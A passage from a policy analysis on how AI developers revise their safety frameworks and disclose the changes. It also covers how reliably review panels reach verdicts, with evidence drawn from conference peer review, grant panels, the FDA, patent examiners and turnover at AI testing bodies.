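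A competitor clause does have one advantage over a later revision, in that the developer states in advance when it will lower its standard. A developer that expects to lower its standard under competitive pressure should say so beforehand and describe the evidence that would show the pressure is real.

### What the law requires

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must also attach to each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises their models.

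A developer could meet these duties without telling readers much. A company can explain why it revised its framework and still leave out half of the individual changes. SB 53 does not define a material modification, so developers have some freedom to decide which changes count. The law also lets developers publish the justification after they make the change. If it had applied to Anthropic's security footnote, the company would have had until 13 June 2025 to justify the footnote, more than three weeks after announcing that it had introduced the protections.

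The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions with accounts before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but these are too few revisions to show what effect the law had. xAI published a new version with 44 material changes on 30 June 2026, and Zhu found no account of it. Zhu may have missed a justification, so this doesn't prove that xAI broke the law.

A legal minimum can also lead a developer to weaken its commitments. Microsoft halved how often it promised to discuss improving its framework, and said it did so to align with regulatory obligations.

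Anthropic handles some of its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which had four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. According to the changelog, the company revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026 "to better align with our evolving threat models". Anthropic has since removed the three older versions from the site that hosted them, so readers can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

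### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its safety framework in April 2026. Anthropic wrote that it had made two minor updates and that neither significantly altered the policy's substance. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments: four weakenings and one addition. The redline marked all five, but two were missing from both the changelog and the accompanying note.

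Anthropic's description and Zhu's count are compatible, because a change can be material in Zhu's sense and still be small. One of the updates shows why readers need to know whether a change makes a threshold easier or harder to cross, as well as how the wording changed. Version 3.0 had set a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that the rate of progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. That makes the threshold clearer but also harder to cross, since doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

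A redline alone would not be enough. Anthropic's contained 15 edits, six of them editorial, and the company did not state in anything it published whether two of the five material changes tightened or loosened the framework. A redline of a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, which Anthropic did not redline, would mark nearly every line. Readers also need the list of changes to find the important ones, and they can use the redline to check that the list is complete.

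Zhu's reliability checks suggest that "material" is clear enough for a legal duty, though developers could object that it is too vague. The coders mostly agreed on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. They disagreed about whether a paragraph of general explanation had announced a particular change, and a list of changes would make that question unnecessary.

A more serious worry is that companies would promise less. A developer that commits to test every model "at four times the computing power of the last" will have to report a weakening if it later chooses six times, while one that commits only to test "when appropriate" will never have anything to report. The duty would therefore work better alongside a minimum standard for what a framework must specify. Listing a bad change also doesn't make it acceptable. But the company that wrote both versions is best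 placed to know what it changed, and the benefits of a list seem well worth a few days of a policy team's time.

### Frameworks since July 2026

Anthropic's newest policy appears to be version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. This is good practice because a reader who compares the two reports can see that Anthropic judged its models against different criteria.

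Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* goes further by archiving the old wording of each goal the company completes or meaningfully changes, with the dates it set and removed the goal. On 6 October, Anthropic completed a goal on internal attacks against its own filters, and it took the goal off the roadmap on 19 October. Anyone can still read the February wording and judge whether the company met the goal. The same format would suit thresholds and safeguards, which matter more. Anthropic also plans to publish a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

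OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, but no new numbered version is publicly known. It wrote that it needed a broader approach covering training as well as release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Zhu found that only 9 of the 41 original commitments survived the 2025 revision without a material change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) therefore understates how much has already changed when it describes most of the existing framework as dating from December 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release, but it is organised around protections and doesn't appear to replace the framework's thresholds.

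OpenAI was right not to rewrite the Critical threshold while it was reviewing Astra. Now that it has released the model, OpenAI has less reason to delay specifying the safeguards a Critical model needs. If it waits until the next such model is nearly ready, it will again be setting the standard with a particular product in mind.

### A procedure for revising a framework

A developer could adopt these rules without waiting for a law:

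1. **Notice.** Publish the proposed text at least 30 days before it takes effect. An urgent tightening can take effect at once, with an explanation within five business days.
2. **Redline and list.** Mark every edit, and list each material change with its direction, the reason and any new evidence. Someone who did not draft the revision checks the list against the redline.
3. **Version and effective date.** Give each version its own number and date, and keep all the old ones online. Never replace a file under the same number.
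4. **Models already under review.** A model stays under the version named on its criteria sheet until that sheet expires. The developer can move it to a newer version only by accepting the whole of it.
5. **No loosening between result and verdict.** From the first capability test of any version of a model until the release decision, no looser criterion can apply to that model unless an outside body, named in advance, agrees in writing.

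The restriction in the last rule has to begin with the first test because developers test unfinished models for months. If it began only with the final results, a company could predict them from an early version's results and change the framework first. The outside body is necessary because the same people often approve both framework changes and releases, as OpenAI's leaders do. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its income would be a weak check, so a government institute or an independent auditor with a fixed term would be better.

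Here is how one entry might look for the developer of Heron 2, the invented model whose criteria sheet cites version 4.1 of the framework:

> Change 3 of 7 in version 4.2 loosens the requirement for filter tests. Version 4.1 required a new test after every update to a model. Version 4.2 requires one only after updates that change how the model responds to dangerous requests, because in 40 earlier updates of other kinds the filter's score never moved by more than half a percentage point. The change was published on 2 March and takes effect on 1 April. It does not apply to Heron 2, whose testing began on 1 March.

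Thirty days' notice would slow some companies down. Two of Anthropic's 2026 versions came only 27 days after the previous one. Under this procedure, the company would probably have combined some of its revisions, which would also have made the policy easier to follow. A developer that frequently releases models will sometimes have two under review under different versions, but a criteria sheet that names the version should prevent most of the confusion.

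The procedure would have changed what happened in two of the three revisions. Anthropic's narrower security standard could not have taken effect before 13 June 2025, and it would not have applied to Claude Opus 4 without outside consent. OpenAI would have had to judge o3 under the old framework, including its persuasion tests, or convince an outside body that those tests were unnecessary. The procedure might not have changed the text of Version 3.0, because Anthropic could have given notice and then adopted the same text, but critics would have had a month to argue about 60 changes to existing commitments, including those that Anthropic's announcement left out.

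## How much a verdict depends on who reviews

Measuring how often a verdict would change if only the reviewers changed requires two groups to judge the same cases independently. Scientists have done this several times with peer review, in which experts decide which papers a conference accepts or which research proposals are funded.

### The same papers before two committees

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited an experiment they had run as organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning conference. They had picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge each one. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

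The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, and many researchers suspected that its decisions had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the 2014 experiment with 882 papers. Two committees with separate reviewers and chairs assessed each paper, and neither knew that another copy existed. They disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%). If they had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, almost exactly the same share as in 2014.

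The organisers then showed the committees each other's reviews and asked for comments. Reviewers thought the paper was a borderline case that could have gone either way in 48% of the answers, stood by the original verdict in 45%, and preferred the other committee's verdict in only 7%. Some disagreements arose because one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two committees disagreed with each other.

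NeurIPS's decisions would have been more arbitrary if it had accepted fewer papers. If it had accepted only the 3% or so that one committee wanted to highlight, the other committee would have left out 89% of them, which is barely better than a lottery. AI safety reviewers who rarely block a model could have the same problem, since which models they block could depend heavily on who is judging.

### Putting a number on agreement

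A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is. NeurIPS reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, the part of the experiment closest to a safety review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed on 95.6% of the 882 papers, because neither flagged most of them.

Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* gives the basic formula, where *pₐ* is how often two reviewers agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance:

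κ = (*pₐ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the accept-or-reject verdicts in 2021, it was (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.34. For the ethics flags, it was about 0.11.

Reviewers often give scores instead of verdicts, and researchers then use the intraclass correlation. Some of the variation in a set of scores exists because the cases really differ, and some because reviewers score the same case differently. The intraclass correlation is the share that comes from the cases:

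ICC = variation between cases / (variation between cases + variation between reviewers of the same case)

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of how well journal reviewers agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17; researchers commonly call 0.75 good. Even these averages may be too high, because small studies reported more agreement than large ones, probably because journals are less likely to publish a small study that finds low agreement. Giving more weight to the large studies lowered the intraclass correlation to 0.23.

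Some studies suggest that peer review is more reliable than this. Kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if reviewers seldom disagree. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that an alternative version of kappa showed substantial agreement among one journal's reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among experts who judged applications for European Union research grants. For AI reviews, where most models pass, the most useful figure may be the simplest one, the share of models blocked by one panel that another panel would also block.

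### Grant panels and the effect of discussion

In 1981 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published a study of US National Science Foundation grants. They sent 150 proposals from three fields to new reviewers. The foundation had funded half of them. They calculated that the new ratings would have reversed a quarter of the decisions, whereas coin tosses would have reversed half. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its own qualities and half on the luck of which reviewers it drew.

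Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was an exaggeration. Nobody had made any new funding decisions. The researchers had ranked the 50 proposals in each field by average rating and counted a reversal whenever one moved between the top and bottom halves, even if it only slipped from 25th to 26th. The foundation's officials also relied on reviewers' written comments, which the rankings left out. The old and new average ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, which Harnad considered perfectly respectable.

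In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the process that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses to award medical research grants, and found no agreement among 43 reviewers about the quality of 25 real applications. In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier explains that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores. AI safety reviewers could likewise reach different verdicts from the same evidence when they apply a phrase like "significantly help".

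Reviewers showed no agreement partly because all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and it is harder to rank good applications than to tell good ones from bad. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 proposals to a different programme. Inter-rater reliability was 0.37 across all 72 proposals but often fell to zero among the best ones. A study of AI safety reviewers that used only borderline models would probably find just as little agreement.

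Reviewers usually discuss a case before they decide. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed four panels of experienced NIH reviewers as they discussed applications from the same pool. They measured agreement before and after discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows for more than two reviewers. Average agreement within panels rose from 0.09 to 0.67, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

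For example, two panels scored the same application on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and in both the assigned reviewers started with an average of 3.0. In one panel, the reviewers ended in agreement at 3.0. In the other, all three had announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that the concerns they had raised were serious and that 4 was a very good score. All three then changed their scores to 5.

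Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that even a unanimous safety panel might have reached a different verdict with different reviewers.

### Adding reviewers

If reviewers make independent errors, averaging their scores cancels some of them out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average, *R*, from the reliability of a single reviewer, *r*, and the number of reviewers, *k*:

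*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34, the figure from Bornmann and colleagues, the combined reliability of three reviewers is (3 × 0.34) / (1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 0.61. The table also includes a lower starting figure of 0.18 from the Norwegian research funder Foundation Dam.

| Number of reviewers | Reliability if one reviewer has 0.34 | Reliability if one reviewer has 0.18 |
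|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Reaching 0.75 would take 6 reviewers in the first case and 14 in the second. The formula can also be used to estimate one reviewer's reliability from the correlation between group averages. In the 1981 study, the correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 were between averages of three or four reviewers, which implies a reliability of about 0.3 for one reviewer, so the two findings are closer than they look.

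The choice of reviewers matters as well as their number. Bornmann and colleagues describe an Australian trial in which a few highly expert readers each assessed every proposal in their own area. With an average of 4.3 readers, their ratings of the researchers reached a reliability of 0.88. An AI developer could copy this by having the same small group judge all its models, but the standard would then be more vulnerable to one or two people leaving.

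Removing unusually strict or lenient reviewers would eliminate only a small part of the disagreement between reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, including Foundation Dam. Stable tendencies of particular reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how much reviewers disagreed. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Cortes and Lawrence similarly found that general strictness or leniency explained about 9% of the variation in scores at NeurIPS, while a reviewer's own opinion of a particular paper explained about 46%.

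Calibrating a new reviewer at handover can therefore correct a general habit of strictness, but much of the disagreement will remain. Hesselberg and colleagues expect more from clearer criteria and more structured review forms, though they think even these would help only gradually.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

Averaging reviewers' scores does not remove an error they all make. If every member of a safety panel works for the developer and underestimates the danger by two points, the panel's average will be two points too low no matter how many members it has.

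Some shared errors also make the panel look more reliable. Suppose all reviewers are reassured by models that refuse politely, whether or not the refusals hold up under pressure. They will then give similar scores to the same model, which raises the intraclass correlation. Suppose also that single scores have 100 units of variation, with 24 from real differences in danger, 10 from the shared mistake and 66 from individual opinion. One reviewer's reliability is then 0.34 and that of a panel of five is 0.72, just as in the table. But the panel's average score has 24 + 10 + 66/5 = 47.2 units of variation, and only 24 of them, or 51%, reflect real differences in danger. Adding more reviewers could never raise that share above 24 out of 34, or 71%.

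Cortes and Lawrence make the same point by imagining two committees that accept papers according to the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would have nothing to do with quality. An AI developer can reduce the errors reviewers share by choosing reviewers with different employers, training and methods. This may lower the measured agreement between reviewers while making the verdict more accurate.

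### Disagreement inside the FDA

A safety regulator has to decide whether a product is too dangerous to sell, whereas a conference committee judges merit. The FDA publishes its internal reviews of each new drug it approves. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined the approval packages for all 174 new drugs from 2011 to 2015 and found at least one disagreement among staff in 42 of them (24%).

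A minority of these disputes were about whether to approve the drug. According to TechTarget's *Disagreements Within FDA About Novel Drug Approvals Common*, staff disagreed about approval in 6.9% of the packages, and 5.7% contained a dispute about which patients should receive the drug. Others concerned safety warnings or the studies a company had to do after approval. Of 155 disagreements, 18 were between reviewers from the same discipline, and the rest were between disciplines or involved the agency's leaders.

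The 24% isn't comparable with the 23% at NeurIPS, because FDA staff work on the same application together and their disagreements do not show how often a second team would have reached a different verdict. The study also leaves out drugs the FDA rejected, where disputes about approval may have been more common.

In *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023) tracked the same 174 drugs after approval and counted new or stronger warnings, safety announcements and withdrawals for safety reasons. Of the drugs that reviewers had disagreed about, 38.1% had at least one of these safety actions, compared with 62.1% of the others.

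Eadie and colleagues suggest that the disputed drugs did not cause more trouble because the arguments led the FDA to take precautions earlier. These drugs more often carried a black box warning, the agency's most prominent kind, from the day of approval (47.7% versus 31.1%). A drug that starts with a strong warning is less likely to need a new one, which would lower the count of later actions. The study cannot prove that disagreement caused the early warnings, because reviewers may have argued more about drugs whose dangers were already obvious. Either way, the results do not support the idea that disputed approvals are careless.

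### What is known about AI reviewers

In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven AI safety experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. They could weigh the same evidence differently, and not all of them graded every area. The institute publishes only the average grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

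It is hard to interpret a small gap between companies without knowing how much the experts' grades varied. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4. If individual experts' grades for a company typically differed from the average by 0.7, the average of seven would have a standard error of about 0.26, roughly as large as the gap. Another seven experts might then rank the two companies in the opposite order. The institute could publish the range of grades in each area without naming the experts.

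The index also grades companies rather than models. In tests of a model's dangerous abilities, graders have the most room to disagree when they rate something like an attack plan. Gupta and colleagues hid which plans a model had influenced, which protects against favouritism, but two experts can still grade the same plan differently.

Developers increasingly use AI models as graders and check them against people. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that low agreement among human reviewers limits how well any other method can agree with them. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34, even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with that reviewer's at only about 0.58 (the square root of 0.34). With the average of five reviewers' scores, the maximum correlation rises to about 0.85. A developer that compares a model grader with one person could therefore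 reject a good grader, and should compare it with the average of several people's scores instead.

High agreement between two model graders is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct, because both may make the same mistakes, particularly if the same company trained them.

The Astra review does not show how often a second group with the same evidence would have reached a different conclusion about release. UK AISI later supported the Critical rating, but it already knew which rating OpenAI had chosen, so its support cannot stand in for an independent second review.

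### A duplicate-panel experiment

A government institute or a group of developers could measure this directly with an experiment like the one at NeurIPS:

1. Prepare 40 dossiers from past and invented reviews, each with test results, transcripts and evidence about safeguards. Remove the names of models and developers. Ten models should be clearly safe, ten clearly dangerous, and twenty close to the line.
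2. In ten of the dossiers, plant a flaw that should decide the case, such as a log showing that a filter blocked the model's answers during the capability test.
3. Choose twelve experienced reviewers and divide them at random into four panels of three.
4. Give every dossier to all four panels. Two panels apply a phrase from a safety framework, such as "sufficiently minimize", and two apply a detailed criteria sheet like the one for Heron 2.
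5. Have each reviewer write down a verdict and the reasons for it before the panel discusses the case and agrees on a joint verdict.

The main result would be how often two panels given the same wording of the criteria reached opposite verdicts. Comparing the two wordings would show whether detailed criteria make verdicts more consistent, and checking verdicts against the planted flaws would show whether detailed criteria also make them more accurate. The organisers should report the close cases separately, since a real review may involve fewer of them. They could also compare individual verdicts with joint ones to see whether discussion brought panels closer together or drove them apart.

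Forty dossiers would give only a rough answer. If two panels disagreed on ten of them, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. With only two panels for each wording, a single persuasive reviewer could also have a large effect on the result, so a larger study should add panels as well as dossiers. At half a day per dossier, the small version would already take 240 working days of experts' time.

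People may also judge differently when nothing depends on the verdict. Harnad notes that the new reviewers in the 1981 study knew their ratings would not count, and that they scored proposals about 7% lower than the original reviewers. To check for this, a developer could have a second panel repeat a random sample of its real reviews. NeurIPS accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either one wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. If two panels disagree about a dangerous model, it makes more sense for the developer to do the opposite and hold the release until somebody has found out why.

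### When the dissenter is right

Some disagreement among reviewers is useful. Harnad argues that a certain amount is essential to science and should not be mistaken for randomness. Bornmann and colleagues cite researchers who consider very high agreement a bad sign, because it may mean that the reviewers are too alike and some are redundant.

In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, reviewers rated the strength of studies on pandemic policies, first alone and then together. Their independent ratings barely agreed, with an alpha of 0.16. After discussion, the group settled on the lowest of the original ratings in 21 of 27 cases, and on one step above it in the other six. The most likely explanation is that one reviewer had often found a problem that the others accepted once they heard about it, although harsh critics may also be more persuasive.

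An average would have hidden those problems. Suppose four reviewers rate the danger of releasing Heron 2 at 2 out of 10, and a fifth rates it at 9 after discovering that the filter does not work in Portuguese. The average of 3.4 looks reassuring, but the fifth is right. If the developer also rewards reviewers for matching their colleagues, the fifth reviewer has a reason to keep quiet next time.

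The best response depends on what the reviewers disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the filter works in Portuguese, someone can test it in an afternoon. The criteria sheet should have settled any question about the standard, such as whether a 93% success rate is good enough, before testing. A developer needs reviewers who look for different problems but judge what they find by the same standard.

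A reviewer's dissent should lead to a check rather than an automatic veto. If each of ten reviewers has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, and the alarms are independent, giving every reviewer a veto would block about 40% of safe models.

The dissenter's reasons should also reach whoever makes the final decision. RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation, reported on a study of how the FDA responded to its outside advisers. In 13 of 27 meetings about safety measures, the agency did not follow the advice, and in 12 of those 13 it did less than the advisers recommended. Across all the meetings in the study, the FDA was more likely to depart from the advice when the advisers were divided. A developer's leaders may likewise feel freer to release a model if they are told only that the panel split four to one. A specific objection, such as that the filter fails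 in Portuguese, would be harder for them to ignore.

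## Keeping the standard constant when reviewers leave

Two careful panels can disagree on a quarter of their cases, so replacing a reviewer could reverse some verdicts even if the new reviewer uses the same criteria sheet. Few studies have followed real reviews through a change of staff. Most of those that did measured how long the review took or how people felt about it, not whether the verdict changed.

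### Changes of reviewer at the FDA's device centre

Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, surveyed more than 200 medical device companies. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA 510(k) process unpredictable and costly, study indicates*, 44% of them had experienced "untimely changes" of key FDA staff during a review, such as the lead reviewer or branch chief. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists supported the survey, and its lead author was a partner at a venture capital firm. FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010) reported the FDA's objection that only about 20% of the companies contacted had replied. If companies with a grievance were more likely to reply, 44% is too high. If none of the companies that didn't reply had experienced such changes, the rate among all those contacted would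 be about 9%.

The FDA accepted part of the complaint. In *Medical Device Pre-Market Programs* (2011), it named very high turnover of reviewers and managers, almost double the rate in its drug and biologics centres, as one root cause of unpredictable reviews. It also listed weak training, a growing workload and poor applications, but did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

Another FDA study, *Analysis of Premarket Review Times Under the 510(k) Program*, came closer to measuring a shifting standard. Staff read letters from September 2010 in which reviewers had asked for more information about 100 devices. In 12% of cases, reviewers wanted data that the agency had not previously requested for that type of device. The FDA considered a third of these requests appropriate and the rest inappropriate. In a second sample, 4% of cases had appropriate new requests and 2% had inappropriate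 ones. Reviewers therefore sometimes raised the standard without good reason, but the study did not examine whether this happened more often after a change of reviewer.

The most direct evidence linking departures to delays is the FDA's finding, reported in The Gray Sheet's *FDA Device Center Analyzes Why It Missed PMA Review Goals*, that reviews of high-risk devices tend to take longer when the medical officer leaves the team. But the longer a review takes, the more likely the medical officer is to leave before it ends. If 2% of medical officers left each month, about 11% of six-month reviews and 30% of 18-month reviews would lose theirs, even if departures caused no delay.

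The FDA later had consultants from Booz Allen Hamilton assess the centre (2016). They wrote that turnover "appeared to impact performance continuity", although departures had declined since 2011 and were about as common as at the US patent office. The centre then introduced a standard handover form. In a follow-up, FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments IV Independent Assessment*, the consultants found that managers filled in the form with enough detail for a successor to finish the work, and concluded that it kept disruption to a minimum. But they relied on interviews and case studies, and did not test whether successors applied the same standard.

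### Experienced and inexperienced patent examiners

The patent office offers a better test because supervisors assign most applications without judging their merits, often by the last digit of the serial number. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,846 applications filed in January 2001. They adjusted for technology field and found that examiners with less than two years' experience granted about 66% of their applications, while those with eight years or more granted about 78%. The most experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier patents. About 24% of the patents they granted had no earlier rejection, compared with about 11% for the newest examiners.

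If these differences persisted after a handover, an application that passed from a veteran to a newcomer would be noticeably less likely to succeed. But Lemley and Sampat compared different examiners at one time and did not study applications that changed hands. Examiners may become more lenient as they gain experience, or the strict ones may leave early. In the first case, an AI developer restores a stricter standard by replacing its reviewers, but in the second, turnover gradually makes the whole team more lenient.

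The patent office's rules may also explain some of the gap. Senior examiners check juniors' work, and examiners get less time per application as they are promoted. In one field, a mid-grade examiner had 31.6 hours to earn the same work credits that a junior had 45.1 hours to earn. A developer might get the same result if it gives its most experienced reviewers the most models to judge.

Lemley and Sampat checked applications that inventors had also filed in Europe. Experience made no detectable difference when the European office had granted the patent, but veterans were more likely than newcomers to grant applications that it had rejected. This could mean veterans overlooked good reasons to refuse, but the European office makes mistakes too, and Lemley and Sampat do not say which group was right.

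### Reviewers who leave for industry

A reviewer's next job may affect the decisions they make before leaving. In the doctoral thesis *The FDA Revolving Door*, Yang (2023) traced the careers of 724 FDA drug reviewers who had worked on 1,121 applications between 2009 and 2019. About a fifth later joined drug companies that had submitted applications during those years.

Drugs approved by senior reviewers who later joined industry had more reports of harmful side effects after they went on sale. Yang interprets this as leniency towards possible employers. Junior reviewers who later joined industry took longer over their reviews, perhaps to show employers how thorough they were. Both patterns were stronger for companies near the reviewer's first industry job or first college, which suggests that reviewers were thinking about where they might work next.

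Reports of side effects are a rough measure of a drug's quality, since they also depend on how many people take the drug and how carefully doctors report problems. Yang also found no evidence that these reviewers were more likely to approve an application at the first attempt. The thesis therefore suggests leniency among senior staff, but it doesn't support a ban on industry jobs. Companies that hired former junior reviewers later produced drugs with fewer reported side effects, so some of their expertise was useful to patients.

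An AI evaluator could respond more narrowly by requiring reviewers to disclose job talks with a developer and to stop judging that developer's models as soon as the talks begin. If a reviewer leaves for a company whose model is still under review, a colleague should recheck the judgements that reviewer made in the company's favour.

### The FDA's upheaval in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary turnover replaces one reviewer at a time, but the FDA's recent losses were much larger and included the people who set policy. BioPharma Dive reported in spring 2026 that the drug centre was on its fifth director since January 2025. The centre had also lost nearly 20% of its staff, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* (2026). Many companies accused the agency of breaking earlier agreements. A government spokesman rejected the criticism and said more than 11,500 people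 had applied for 1,000 new reviewer jobs.

The departures are not the only possible cause of the changed decisions, because other things changed at the same time. Under a new fast-track programme, a committee of senior officials votes on drug approvals and staff reviewers have no say, so a decision could change even if every reviewer had stayed. George Tidmarsh, the drug centre's director at the time, and another senior official declined to sign approvals under the programme because of doubts about who had the legal authority. The FDA also planned to change its criteria by generally requiring one large trial instead of two.

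The complaints are a biased sample as well, because companies whose agreements survived had no reason to call a reporter. In the uniQure dispute, the FDA reversed itself after two top officials had left. The change of officials may explain the reversal, but so may the scrutiny that lawmakers and the White House had been giving such cases.

To better estimate the effect of turnover, a researcher could look at companies with written agreements and compare those whose lead reviewer left with those in the same FDA division whose lead reviewer stayed. If the FDA changed its position equally often in both groups, policy or pressure from above would be a better explanation than the loss of reviewers.

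### The US government's AI testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and other staff in 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 the department appointed Collin Burns as director and removed Burns within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic.

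The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director. There was still no permanent director in November.

The centre had meanwhile stopped publishing its test results. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop, and asked them to let it publish where possible. By October the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior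 officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

In November, two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that political officials could alter or suppress findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

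None of this shows that the centre now tests models to a different standard. Its directors changed, but the engineers who run the tests may have stayed and kept using the same tasks. Outsiders could have checked by comparing reports from before and after each change of director, but the centre stopped publishing its reports. The new reporting line may matter more than any departure, because a tester can apply the same standard for years and still have no influence if someone else decides what happens to the results.

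### OpenAI's dismissals

A developer can also remove reviewers. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

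The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported that month. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

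Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rule covered it. A company may have a good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person is also a critic. But colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to share may keep their objections to themselves. A developer could reduce that risk by writing down in advance what reviewers may tell an outside evaluator, and by asking someone outside the reviewers' chain of command to check any dismissal made during a review.

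Dismissal also makes a handover harder, because a fired reviewer may lose access to unfinished work the same day, whereas one who resigns may have a month to explain it. If the reviewer never recorded or shared the reasons for their doubts, the developer loses those reasons.

### Replacing the judges halfway through

The machine learning conference ICLR had to replace many judges at once during its 2026 review. In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles its submissions, exposed the names of reviewers and others who were supposed to be anonymous. Authors could have used the names to pressure reviewers. The organisers reportedly assigned papers to new area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, and reset the scores to their values from before reviewers discussed the papers with authors.

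The reset kept the reviewers' original judgements and removed later changes that might have resulted from pressure, along with honest ones. If an author had shown a reviewer that a supposed error was not an error, the reset erased the higher score, and the new area chair had to notice the author's explanation and give it proper weight.

An AI developer could face a similar problem if executives learned which reviewer opposed a release and began lobbying that person. The developer could appoint a new judge and return to the verdicts reviewers had recorded before the lobbying began. It should set aside opinions formed after that point but still consider facts discovered then. If someone found that a test server had failed, for example, the new judge could confirm the failure from the logs.

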